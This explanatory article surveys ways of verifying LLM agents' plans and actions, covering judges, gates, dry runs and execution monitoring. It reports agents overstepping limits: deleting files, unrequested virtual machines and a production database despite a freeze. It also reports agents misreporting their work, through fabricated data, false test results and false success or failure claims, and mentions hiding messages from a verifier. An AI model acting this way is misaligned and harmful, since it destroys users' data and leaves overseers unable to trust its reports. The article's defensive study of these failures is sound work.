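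The comparison supports the claim that GPT-5 can usually write a formal description that leads to the right answer. Ramani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that their findings highlight the value of formal verification. But a model checker's result is only as reliable as the description it checks, and here the description came from the same language model whose judgment the researchers wanted to improve on. The method would be more useful if a person reviewed the description once and then reused it to check many plans.

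Their rule for the goal also has a weakness. It has the form F(goal), which only requires the goal to be true at some point, so on its own it would accept a plan that archives both files and then moves one back.

### Language models as judges

Early attempts to have language models criticise their own plans went badly. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) compared a language model with the plan validator VAL as critics on 100 Blocksworld tasks. The system solved 55 tasks with the language model and 88 with VAL, mainly because the language model approved many invalid plans. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024) found that self-criticism often made a model's final answer worse than its first.

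These findings describe older models. GPT-5 scored 99.6% in the 2025 test when judging small, fully described tasks of a similar kind. The method of criticism has also changed. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) has the model write out the state and check each action's preconditions in turn, following the same algorithm as the validator but in prose.

Judging a plan is harder without an exact description of what the actions do. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as judges on 100 recordings of household tasks, such as making a sandwich. The models had to identify unnecessary, contradictory and missing steps. Recall is the share of real faults that a judge found, and precision is the share of its objections that were correct.

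| Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 71% |

Even the judge with the highest recall missed one fault in five. In a further test, a second model revised the steps and the judge checked them again, for up to five rounds. The best combination, with Gemini 2.5 in both roles, reached 89% recall and 99% precision. The judges often missed inefficiencies that depended on context, such as picking up an object long before using it, and sometimes flagged necessary preparation as a fault.

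People had performed the recorded steps, so the test did not measure how well the judges find faults in plans written by language models. Many of the faults were also harmless. For example, picking up a remote control while cooking wastes time but doesn't make the plan fail. Dantas and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias.

Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, argue that language-model judges miss faults in the connections between steps because each step sounds reasonable on its own. In their example, a plan creates a poster and a chart, then sends each image to the tool meant for the other. They represent a plan as a graph, with tools as nodes and dependencies as arrows, and train a small neural network on correct plans and deliberately damaged copies. The network scores the whole plan and marks the risky parts for a language model to correct. In relative terms, this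 improved the choice of tools by 2%, the connections by 9% and the share of completely correct plans by 16% over the best alternative. The scores are estimates, so a high score does not guarantee that a plan works.

### A model proposes and sound checkers decide

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a design called LLM-Modulo. A language model suggests a plan, and a set of checkers tests it. If any checker finds a fault, the language model receives the error report and tries again. The loop ends when every checker accepts the plan or the system runs out of attempts. The checkers that decide whether a plan is correct must be sound, meaning they never accept an invalid plan. VAL can be this kind of checker for PDDL tasks, and other checkers might test a budget or a timetable.

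We can calculate why soundness matters. Suppose a share p of the language model's plans are valid, and the checker accepts every valid plan and a share b of the invalid ones. The probability that an accepted plan is valid is

p / (p + (1 − p)b)

A sound checker never accepts an invalid plan, so every plan it accepts is valid. Suppose instead that a judge accepts every valid plan but also 20% of invalid ones. If 40% of proposed plans are valid, an accepted plan is valid 77% of the time, but if only 5% are valid, that falls to 21%. An unsound judge is therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where it is needed most. Allowing more attempts doesn't make an accepted plan more likely to be valid, because the loop stops at the first plan the judge accepts.

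More attempts help when the checker is sound. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of being valid, the probability that at least one of ten is valid is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* tested a strategy in which a language model made many guesses and a sound checker picked out any correct ones. The strategy performed well even when the model got no error reports.

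The loop may not find a plan. It runs until its limit if the language model never produces a valid plan or if the task is unsolvable. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues still recommend validators to agent designers, because inapplicable actions were the most common cause of failure in their tests.

### Valid only in the model

These guarantees hold only in the action model, so a validator cannot detect a wrong translation into PDDL or a missing effect.

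For example, a validator whose action model left out links between folders would have accepted the script that reportedly deleted 48,000 files through links in a mirror. It would have done so even if it had a rule against deleting project files and had been proved correct.

When a move overwrites an older file called "report", the two-file model can't represent the loss, because it uses one name for both the older file and the one that replaces it.

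### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed to base the safety of powerful AI systems on checks of this kind. They call the approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which defines which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model.

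The AI system's outputs take effect only if the verifier can show that they meet the specification, possibly with a stated probability. A plan validator is a small example of this design. Its world model is an action model, and its specification is a rule such as "no file is ever without a copy".

The main objection is that nobody can write an adequate world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Developers would have to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, compares the proposal with the models structural engineers use to estimate how much load a bridge can bear.

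*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the world model must be correct but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a safety proof without predicting the exact temperature. In formal methods, such a model is called a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For the deletion script, the model could include the possibility that deleting a folder also deletes any file on the disk that a link might lead to. The verifier would then reject the script unless the agent first showed that the mirror contained no links.

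This is the same trade-off as in cautious learning of action models. The more possible effects the model allows for, the more safe plans the verifier rejects. For example, a model in which any action might delete any file would be sound, but the verifier would reject every useful plan.

The response also suggests ways to rely less on the world model:

- A monitor can compare what happens with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler, more cautious controller if they differ.
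- The verifier can prove only that this backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps, which is easier than proving that a long plan is safe.
- The verifier can require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. Otherwise an untrustworthy AI system could hide a message in its choice among valid plans. The 100! orders in which it could move a hundred files are enough to encode about 525 bits.

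In the comments on the post, one critic called the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible" and asked for a working demonstration. This critic supported monitoring but pointed out that a real guarantee would make it unnecessary. Another asked how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a model would need to rule out manipulation. The post does not claim to solve every AI risk, and it cites aviation and railways as areas where related methods already work. According to the post, AI tools should make larger models feasible.

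Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and concluded that no system formally guarantees that an LLM agent's plan is safe for a whole task. They found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while also capturing the meaning of the requirements and keeping the agent useful. The evidence is thin, and seven of the survey's nine main claims received the lowest rating for certainty.

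The policies of Arya and colleagues come close to the proposal on a small scale. They have a world model, explicit safety requirements and a verifier that can reject what the language model writes. But the researchers also defined the grid, including the exact probability of slipping, so they did not need to check whether the world model matched reality.

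## Checking a single action before it runs

A validator needs a complete plan, and an LLM agent that chooses one step at a time doesn't have one. When the agent proposes to move report, it may not yet have chosen an action for notes. The harness, the code that executes the model's tool calls, can still test each proposed action just before running it. A program that does this is called a gate.

A gate's advantage over a validator is that it can check an action against the actual disk instead of a predicted state, because the earlier actions have already run. But it can't check how the action will affect later ones. Suppose the user wants both files in archive and the folder locked at the end, and the agent proposes to lock archive first. The folder exists and is unlocked, so the gate allows the action. It must then block both moves because the folder is locked, and the agent has no way to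 unlock it. A validator with the whole plan would have found the problem before the agent locked anything.

### A gate for a household robot

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for robots in a simulated home. The gate is about 250 lines of ordinary Python and calls no language model. It tracks five things: where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. People wrote the preconditions by hand.

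| Action | Precondition |
|---|---|
| Pick up an object | The robot has found an object and is holding nothing |
| Place an object somewhere | The robot is holding something and has arrived at that place |
| Put an object in a container | The container is open |
| Open, close, switch on or switch off an object | The robot has found that object |

The gate tests preconditions and updates its state as a validator does. When it refuses an action, it sends the language model a short text giving a reason from a fixed list, such as "no find before pick", and the model revises its steps. A gate for the two files could likewise record which folders exist and refuse to move report with the reason "destination missing".

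In SAGE, the model divides each task into two to five sub-goals and writes a few steps for each. When a step fails, the model rewrites only the remaining steps for that sub-goal. In tests where the researchers caused a failure partway through, replanning this way took an average of 1.18 model calls, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that replanned everything. All the methods recovered every time.

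Bui and colleagues measured the gate's own effect by switching it on and off for several planners, using four language models and 38 tasks. The gate blocked 206 actions. They compared the share of steps that the simulator accepted, a figure the gate has no access to. With the gate on, this share rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner that wrote its whole plan at once without any checks. The other planners gained between 1.6 and 8.1 points, which could be due to chance.

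On a separate benchmark, VirtualHome, the gate raised the share of executable plans by 3.7 percentage points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 3.6 points for one with 7 billion, but lowered it by 1.5 points for one with 14 billion. The share of plans that achieved the user's goals did not change. All of these models are small, so a leading model might gain very little.

SAGE's gate also computes its state from the actions' stated effects instead of observing it. If the robot drops a cup without reporting an error, the gate's state still lists the cup as in the robot's hand. Someone also has to write the preconditions, although a program recovered 14 of 16 rules from records of successful and failed actions.

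### Clean failures and silent failures

Most of the actions that SAGE blocks would have failed anyway, because the simulator would have rejected them. An action that goes through and does the wrong thing is more dangerous. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, sorts the outcomes of an action into three classes:

- **Success:** the action has the intended effect.
- **Clean failure:** the action has no effect, and the agent finds out, so it can try something else.
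- **Silent failure:** the action takes effect differently from what was intended and raises no error.

The Unix command `mv report archive` moves the file `report into the folder `archive`, but if the folder is missing, it renames the file to `archive` without reporting an error. Adding a slash at the end, as in `mv report archive/`, marks `archive` as a folder, so on Linux the command produces an error message if the folder is missing.

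Silent failures are hard to count because nothing signals them. To count them, Althoubi specified the correct result of every test action before running anything, then compared the actual results with the specified ones.

The first test used 9,930 shell commands for 482 installed programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from a public collection of examples. Althoubi made the rest invalid in four ways, with 1,986 commands of each kind.

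| Error | How the gate looks for it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not exist | Looks up the program's name | 100% |
| Malformed syntax | Runs the shell's own parser without executing the command | 100% |
| Invalid long option, such as `--colr` | Compares the option with the program's help text | 91.6% |
| Invalid short option, such as `-q` | Compares the option with the program's help text | 91.6% |

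Altogether, the gate caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Every false alarm involved a real option that the gate had failed to extract from the help text. When the gate skipped options with one dash and several letters, which are often ambiguous, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it missed no additional errors. However, none of the invalid commands had an error in such an option, so the test could not have shown whether skipping them lets errors through. Althoubi recommends blocking a command for the first two types of error and only warning about suspicious options. The whole check typically takes under three milliseconds.

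In the test, four commands out of five were invalid, and an alarm was correct 97.5% of the time. Real agents probably make far fewer mistakes of this sort. All 42 commands that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid. If 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, the same gate would be right in only about a third of its alarms:

0.05 × 0.958 / (0.05 × 0.958 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 34%

Most of these commands would have failed cleanly without a gate, because the shell reports a missing program and most programs reject an unknown option. So for shell commands, the gate mainly saves the agent a wasted step.

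### Why quoted text is safer than a line number

Althoubi's second test directly examined silent failures in edits to program code. A coding agent usually reads a file, decides on a change and sends an edit to a program that applies it. If the file changes between the agent reading it and the program applying the edit, the edit may land in the wrong place. Althoubi used 640 edits to 224 Python files, and altered the files by changing the indentation or adding or removing lines above the target.

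| How the edit identifies its place | Applied correctly after the file changed | Failed silently after the file changed |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the old text, exact match required | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotes the old text, differences in spacing allowed | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quotes the old text, approximate match allowed | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Quotes the lines around the change (a unified diff) | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
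| Gives line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

The remaining edits failed cleanly. Edits that replaced a whole function by name silently replaced the wrong one 12.7% of the time, even in unchanged files, because another function in the file had the same name.

An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 works in any file with at least 52 lines, even if the text on those lines has changed. An edit that quotes the text to be replaced includes what the agent expects to find there. If that text has changed, the quotation no longer matches, and the program can refuse the edit.

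Silent failures also become more common with looser text matching. When Althoubi let the program take the first of several exact matches instead of refusing, silent failures rose from zero to 2.0%. With approximate matching, 39.3% of edits that changed several places at once failed silently because each quotation was shorter.

Althoubi's own program, Robust-Apply, first requires a quotation of a minimum length. It applies the edit if there is exactly one match, ignoring spacing if necessary. Otherwise, it accepts an approximate match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the next-best match by at least 0.20. It failed silently once in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for approximate matching without these conditions. The agent has to try again when an edit is refused, but a misplaced edit may go unnoticed for a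 long time.

The same principle applies to move(report, work, archive). The origin, work, is redundant if only one file is called "report", but it lets a gate detect that somebody has already moved the file. A deletion command could similarly include the number of files the agent expects to remove, and the harness could refuse to run it if the actual number is different.

None of this tests whether the change is the right one. An edit can quote the old text exactly and still introduce a bug, and a valid command can delete the wrong file. The numbers come from artificial errors on a single Linux machine, with only nine edits from a real model. They show how each form of edit behaves when a file changes, but not how often agents encounter such changes in practice.

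### The same command with a different effect

In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model used in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had deleted their files. One of them, founder Matt Shumer, lost almost everything on his Mac, according to *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026). Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said that most often the model had tried to redefine the HOME variable to point to a temporary directory, and had then deleted the user's home directory by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026).

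HOME is an environment variable, a named value that the shell makes available to programs. It normally holds the path of the folder that contains all of a user's documents and settings. Before running a command, the shell replaces `$HOME` with the current value. Suppose an agent sets HOME to a temporary folder, does some work there, and cleans up with

```
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

This command deletes the temporary folder if the new value is still in effect. Otherwise, it deletes the user's home directory, which could happen if the harness starts a new shell for every command. Sottiaux didn't specify in the statement how the mistake arose, so the new shell is only one possible cause.

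Althoubi's shell gate would accept this command because the syntax is correct, the program `rm` exists, and both options are real. But the command's effect depends on the value of HOME, which doesn't appear in the text. Similarly, the reported loss of 48,000 files through links in a mirror depended on where the links led.

The deletions happened mostly when users had given Codex full access to the computer, without its sandbox and without auto-review. According to OpenAI's documentation, the default sandbox lets Codex write only to the current folder and temporary folders, and prevents it from altering the project's version history. Inside that sandbox, the mistaken command could have deleted files only in those folders. Auto-review checks for high-risk actions and rejects them, Sottiaux says in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*.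 Sottiaux called the incidents extremely rare. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* adds that OpenAI planned to steer more users towards safer permission settings.

Other companies' models have made similar mistakes. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 deleted a developer's 700 GB data folder, including a week of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, had asked for a script to clean up temporary files left by agents. Claude deleted the folder while testing whether the script was safe, and the article attributes the deletion to a collision between variables.

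### Dry runs, plans and copies

A preview shows an action's effects before they happen. Many programs offer a dry run, which lists what they would do without doing it. For example, the file-synchronising program rsync and the Git command that removes untracked files both have one.

Terraform manages servers and databases from a user's description of the systems that should exist. It compares this description with its record of the systems that do exist, and produces a plan that lists everything it would create, change or destroy. Some properties of a database can't be changed after it is created, so a one-line edit to the description can mean destroying the database and creating an empty one. The plan shows this consequence, which is easy to miss in the edit. The user can save a plan and later apply exactly that plan, but Terraform won't apply it if its record has changed since.

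The standard Unix commands for moving and deleting files have no dry run, but a harness can construct one. It can replace the variables in a deletion command with their values, follow any links, and list the files the command would delete. In the July incidents, the list would have contained the user's documents. The harness should then delete the exact path it checked rather than run the original command, because `$HOME` might have a different value by then.

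OpenAI's Codex now appears to verify the target of every deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which cites The Decoder.

A dry run shows only the effects its programmers thought of. It may list the rows a command would delete from a database but omit the e-mails that another program sends whenever a row is deleted. The list can also be out of date by the time the command runs.

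Running the action on a copy avoids having to predict its effects. The agent works on a copy of the folder, the harness compares the copy before and after, and the changes reach the original only if they are acceptable. The comparison also reveals effects that nobody foresaw, as long as they stay inside the copy. Database transactions similarly hold back a group of changes until the program commits or cancels them. A copy can't be used to preview a payment or an e-mail to a real customer, and it has to be separate from the original. The mirror in the September incident was a copy, but its links led back to the original files.

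A snapshot that the harness restores after an error is less useful against silent failures because, as Althoubi points out, they raise no error to trigger the restoration.

If no preview is available, a language model can predict the effects, with the errors that such predictions involve.

### What the agent does after a refusal

A refusal prevents one action, but the agent then chooses another. 鹭羽's article retells a case from OpenAI's own documentation of GPT-5.6. A user asked the model to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3, but the model could not find them where the user had said they were. The failed search had done no harm, and the model could have asked what to do. Instead it chose machines 5, 6 and 7, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be lost. A gate that tested only whether the target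 existed would have allowed this, because machines 5, 6 and 7 all existed.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of a gate that enforces rules over a whole task. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers by calling tools that read and change a database. It has 50 airline tasks, such as changing a reservation, and 115 retail tasks, such as changing an order. The rules require the agent to verify the customer's identity, obtain explicit consent before irreversible changes, and never make up data such as customer numbers.

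The researchers tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs. In the simplest, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model also wrote a plan for each turn and acted as a verifier that could reject the proposed action and give a reason. The verifier had only general instructions in one of these designs, and was also given the domain's rules in the other. With three runs of each task, the tests produced 2,970 episodes.

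In the table, the first figure is the share of tasks completed correctly, and the second is the share completed correctly without breaking any rule.

| Model and domain | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
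| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The verifier stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule. Yet in every setting but one, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. Adding a verifier also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8, an overhead that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

The researchers conclude that agents are bad at finding a permitted alternative after a refusal. They report a recovery rate (the share of episodes that still succeeded after an intervention) of 21% for GPT-OSS-20B in simpler tasks and near zero in complex retail tasks. But the retail figure of zero for GPT-OSS-20B comes from only three rejections, all of which they class as safety rejections. After policy rejections, which were much more common, the success rate was between 21% and 26% for airline tasks, and for retail tasks it was about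 17% with GPT-OSS-20B and 6% with GLM-4-9B.

These rates are close to the models' overall success rates, so a rejection seems to have made little difference. Across all episodes with a verifier, agents succeeded in 18.7% of those with a rejection but no tool error, and in 21.3% of those with neither. The rate fell to 7.7% when both occurred, though those tasks may have been harder. All these figures count a task as a success even if the agent broke a rule.

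The table also shows that compliant success rates were at most 2.6% without a verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rates. A more likely explanation is that it missed the most common violation, making up data, which GPT-OSS-20B did in 93.7% of its retail episodes. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the model searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted this. The verifier's published instructions require it to approve tools that search for a customer's identity, so it would probably have approved this call.

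Also, after three consecutive rejections, the last proposal ran anyway, which would be a serious flaw in a real gate. This happened in only 28 episodes, so it had little effect on the results.

Sah and colleagues propose, but did not test, a stricter gate for made-up data. An ordinary program would check whether each identifier in a tool call had appeared in an earlier tool result, and refuse the call if it hadn't. Names and postcodes that come from the customer would need a similar check against the conversation.

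Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding in their survey, but note that it rests on one study and needs independent replication. They attribute the low rate of compliant success to agents finding other unsafe routes. That doesn't explain why the rate was just as low for GPT-OSS-20B without a verifier. Both models are small by late 2026 standards, and each had to check its own work. A replication with a stronger agent and a separate verifier would show whether the problem is with gates in general or only with this design.

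## Checking what an action did

A gate can refuse an action before it runs, but afterward the agent has to observe the environment to find out what the action did. An agent that skips this step keeps planning from the state it expected, even if the actual state is different.

### A folder that was never created

In July 2025, while trying out Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked it to rename the folder it was in and move the contents to a new folder. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent noted that it couldn't rename a folder from inside it. It proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files there, the same plan as for report and notes.

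According to Gupta, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and started moving files. Each file then took the name of the missing folder and overwrote the one before it. Slashdot quotes the agent's later statement that the command "likely failed silently" and adds that only the last file survived. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July and treats the details as the user's report.

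It is not certain that the files were lost in this way. Windows has two command shells, and their documentation describes different results.

| Shell | First file moved to a missing folder | Next file moved to the same name |
|---|---|---|
| PowerShell | Takes the folder's name | Stays where it was, with an error message, unless the command includes the "force" option |
| Command Prompt | Takes the folder's name | Overwrites the first file after asking for confirmation, or without asking in a batch script |

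The PowerShell row is based on Microsoft's *Move-Item*. The other row takes the renaming from tldr's *move*, a short command guide, and the confirmation rule from Microsoft. Gupta labelled the session record a PowerShell conversation. If PowerShell also ran the moves, no file after the first would have been lost, according to its documentation.

Programmers on Hacker News disagreed about what the Windows Command Prompt does when told to move several files to a single name that doesn't exist. One wrote that it refuses, and another that it creates the folder. A third pointed out that the agent's own listing showed no file with the new name, although the last file should have been there. Gupta had disclosed knowing almost nothing about the Windows command line and using AI to help write the analysis.

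In all the accounts, the agent never confirmed that the folder existed. The following table shows what would happen to the two files as a result if each move overwrites the previous file.

| Step | Actual result | Lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. make-folder(archive) | Nothing changes | Nothing |
| 2. move(report, work, archive) | Report becomes a file called "archive" | Only its name |
| 3. move(notes, work, archive) | Notes replaces that file | The contents of report |

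If the agent had read the parent folder after step 1, it would have stopped the plan before changing any file. A check after step 2 would still have been in time, because the agent could have changed the file's name back to report. But checking only that something called "archive" exists would have missed the error at that point, because the misnamed file has that name. The agent has to check that archive is a folder, or that report is inside it.

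Gemini CLI may not have been able to check whether the new folder existed. The folder was supposed to be outside the project directory, and the agent wrote afterwards that its security constraints kept it from searching there. Even so, if it couldn't confirm that the folder existed, it had a reason not to move files into it.

### Shakey's triangle tables

Roboticists dealt with this problem half a century earlier. The Stanford Research Institute worked on a mobile robot called Shakey from 1966 to 1972 (Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey The Robot*). A program called STRIPS wrote Shakey's plans, and another, PLANEX1, carried them out. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains that PLANEX1 executes only the part of a plan needed to complete the task and can repeat parts of the plan.

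Execution monitoring means comparing the observed state with what the plan requires while an agent carries out the plan. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972), Fikes, Hart and Nilsson stored plans for this purpose in a format called a triangle table. They also replaced the particular objects in a plan with parameters, so that STRIPS could reuse all or part of the plan as a single action in later plans.

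A triangle table records where each needed fact comes from. In the usual layout, which Wilensky shows in lecture slides, an action's preconditions are in the row to its left and its effects are in the column below it. The version here gives each action a row for what it needs and a column for what it supplies, but leaves out effects that nothing later uses.

| | True at the start | From step 1 | From step 2 | From step 3 |
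|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Step 1** needs | archive is absent | | | |
| **Step 2** needs | report in work | archive exists | | |
| **Step 3** needs | notes in work | archive exists | | |
| **The goal** needs | | | report in archive | notes in archive |

The conditions that must be true before a given step are in that step's row and all the rows below it, counting only the columns for earlier steps and the start. Before step 3, notes must be in work, archive must exist, and report must be in archive. Notes doesn't have to be in archive yet, because step 3 will put it there.

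Regression, the backward computation from a condition to what must hold before an action, produces the same lists:

- C₄, the goal: {report in archive, notes in archive}
- C₃, before moving notes: {notes in work, archive exists, report in archive}
- C₂, before moving report: {report in work, notes in work, archive exists}
- C₁, before creating the folder: {archive is absent, report in work, notes in work}

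If Cᵢ holds, the plan from step i onwards will reach the goal, provided the action model is correct and nothing interferes. After each action, the agent observes the state and tests the conditions from last to first. It stops if C₄ holds, and otherwise takes step i for the first Cᵢ it finds true.

| What the agent observes | First condition that holds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague has created archive and moved report there | C₃ | Skips to step 3 |
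| Step 1 ran, but archive is still absent | C₁ | Repeats step 1 |
| Somebody has moved report back to work | C₂ | Repeats step 2 |
| Both files are in archive | C₄ | Stops |
| Report has disappeared | None | Makes a new plan, or reports that it cannot |

In the Gemini case, this procedure would have made the agent try to create the folder again instead of moving files. If the cause of the failure was permanent, such as a lack of permission, the agent would have kept trying forever, because C₁ would stay true. A practical system therefore needs a limit on retries, after which it looks for another plan or asks the user.

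The table can also exclude states from which the agent could easily continue. Suppose a colleague creates archive and moves notes there, but leaves report in work. This plan moves report first, so none of the four conditions holds and the agent has to replan, even though step 2 alone would finish the task. A partially ordered plan avoids this because it covers both orders. With ten files and archive in place, the files can be split between the two folders in 1,024 ways. A plan with a fixed order covers 11 of them, while a partially ordered plan covers them all.

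### Which surprises matter

An agent could instead predict the complete state after each action and investigate any difference from the state it observes. Before step 3, it would check all six fluents in the example, whereas C₃ mentions three. If work also held a hundred unrelated files, the agent would investigate whenever somebody moved one of them, even though the move would not affect the plan.

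Checking only what the plan needs avoids these interruptions, but it can miss damage. Suppose archive already contained an older file called "report", and step 2 replaced it. C₃ is true, the remaining step works, and the agent reaches the goal without detecting the loss. Comparing the complete file listing, with sizes and dates, would have revealed it.

A reasonable compromise is to check the conditions the rest of the plan depends on and a short list of things that must never change, such as the contents of files the user did not mention. The agent can also check more thoroughly before an action it cannot undo. Before deleting the work folder, for instance, it should confirm that both files in archive are complete, even if it skipped this check after each move.

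A mismatch doesn't show whether the agent should repeat the action, change the plan or correct its action model. A folder may fail to appear because the disk was briefly unavailable, because its name contains a forbidden character, or because the agent lacks permission to write there. Trying again distinguishes the disk problem from the other two, and trying a simpler name can distinguish a forbidden character from missing permission.

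EvoBelief, the system by Wang and colleagues that learns rules from failed predictions, can keep several rival hypotheses. It runs an experiment to decide between them only if the result could change what the agent does next. It fixes in advance which results would support or refute a hypothesis, and it treats the test as inconclusive if the agent never observed that the required condition held. A confirmed rule can lose that status when later observations contradict it. In a simulated reactor laboratory where agents had to discover quantitative laws, EvoBelief completed 83.3% of the normal tasks and 58.3% of the harder ones, while the other systems completed none.

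### Agents that report success without looking

Most LLM agents have no list of conditions like C₁ to C₄, so the model decides whether to query the state. The agents tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made a fresh query before only 7.3% of their actions. The limit on calls does not explain this, because the agents had enough calls to read the task, query the state before every step of a shortest plan and submit the result.

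Adding components hardly changed the rate. It was 6.4% for ReAct, in which the model writes a reasoning step and then makes one tool call, 8.7% for a version that kept notes on its malformed calls, and 6.7% for a version in which a second call to the same model reviewed every proposed action. The reviewer was given the same history as the agent and could not query the state. In the version with the reviewer, actions with unmet preconditions ended 66% of episodes on solvable tasks, compared with 67% for ReAct.

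The same data show how often the agents wrongly claimed success. To finish a task, an agent had to submit, which counted as a claim that the goal had been met. The published rates imply that ReAct made about 52 such claims in 160 episodes on solvable tasks, about 15 of them false. With the critic, the rates imply no false claims, because every episode that missed the goal without breaking a precondition ran out of calls before the agent submitted. The critic could therefore stop unfounded claims of success, but the success rate did not rise. The samples are small and none of the models is recent, so current agents may behave quite differently.

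A case from the same week as the Gemini incident involved a different kind of false report. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building a prototype with an agent from the coding service Replit. Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, quoting Ars Technica's coverage, reports that the agent deleted a production database with records on 1,206 executives despite an instruction to freeze all changes. Lemkin also said it had produced false test results and filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

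The agent then reported that the data could not be restored. This was also wrong, because the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. An unverified report of failure can also do harm if the user believes it and gives up on the data.

Both July incidents are single cases that the users described themselves, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. An agent's explanation of its own mistake is poor evidence. After the files were gone, Gemini said the folder command had probably failed, but it was guessing from the conversation.

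The harness can reduce the problem by running checks automatically instead of relying on the model to run them. It could list the parent folder after every folder creation and add the result to the conversation, and it could withhold a claim of success until a program has tested the goal. Testing is easy for a goal like "both files are in archive" and much harder for "the report is well written".

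### Comparing the final state with the intended one

Benchmarks need a similar test to decide whether an agent has succeeded. τ-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks, starts each task from a known database and stores the changes a correct solution makes. When the conversation ends, a program compares the actual database with the intended one and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. τ²-bench, a successor from 2025, includes tasks in which the simulated customer can also change the state, for example by switching a setting on a phone.

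This method correctly fails an agent that claims to have cancelled an order without doing so, however convincing its message. Agents may take any route to the result, and unwanted changes count as errors if they are still in the database at the end. For the two files, the test would compare the final folders and the contents of every file with a stored correct version.

But many different sequences of actions can lead to the same final state. In the example with two disks, deleting report before writing the new copy is risky, but it leaves the same folders as the safe order. A customer-service agent might similarly cancel the wrong booking and then restore it, or change a reservation without asking for the customer's consent. Reading another customer's record does not change the database.

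Such hidden violations can be very common. When Sah and colleagues tested verifiers, GPT-OSS-20B without a verifier broke a rule in every airline task it completed correctly.

An agent can also pass by accident. In some airline tasks the correct response is to refuse the request, so the database should end up unchanged. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. A benchmark can guard against this by publishing the do-nothing agent's score next to the others, and by testing separately whether agents explained the refusal.

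To catch harmful intermediate steps, a test has to examine the record of actions as well as the result. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did this by checking every action against a formal model and ending the episode at the first violation. Somebody has to write down which actions the model allows in each state. This is feasible for a small simulated world but laborious for a real company's systems.

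### When the observation itself misleads

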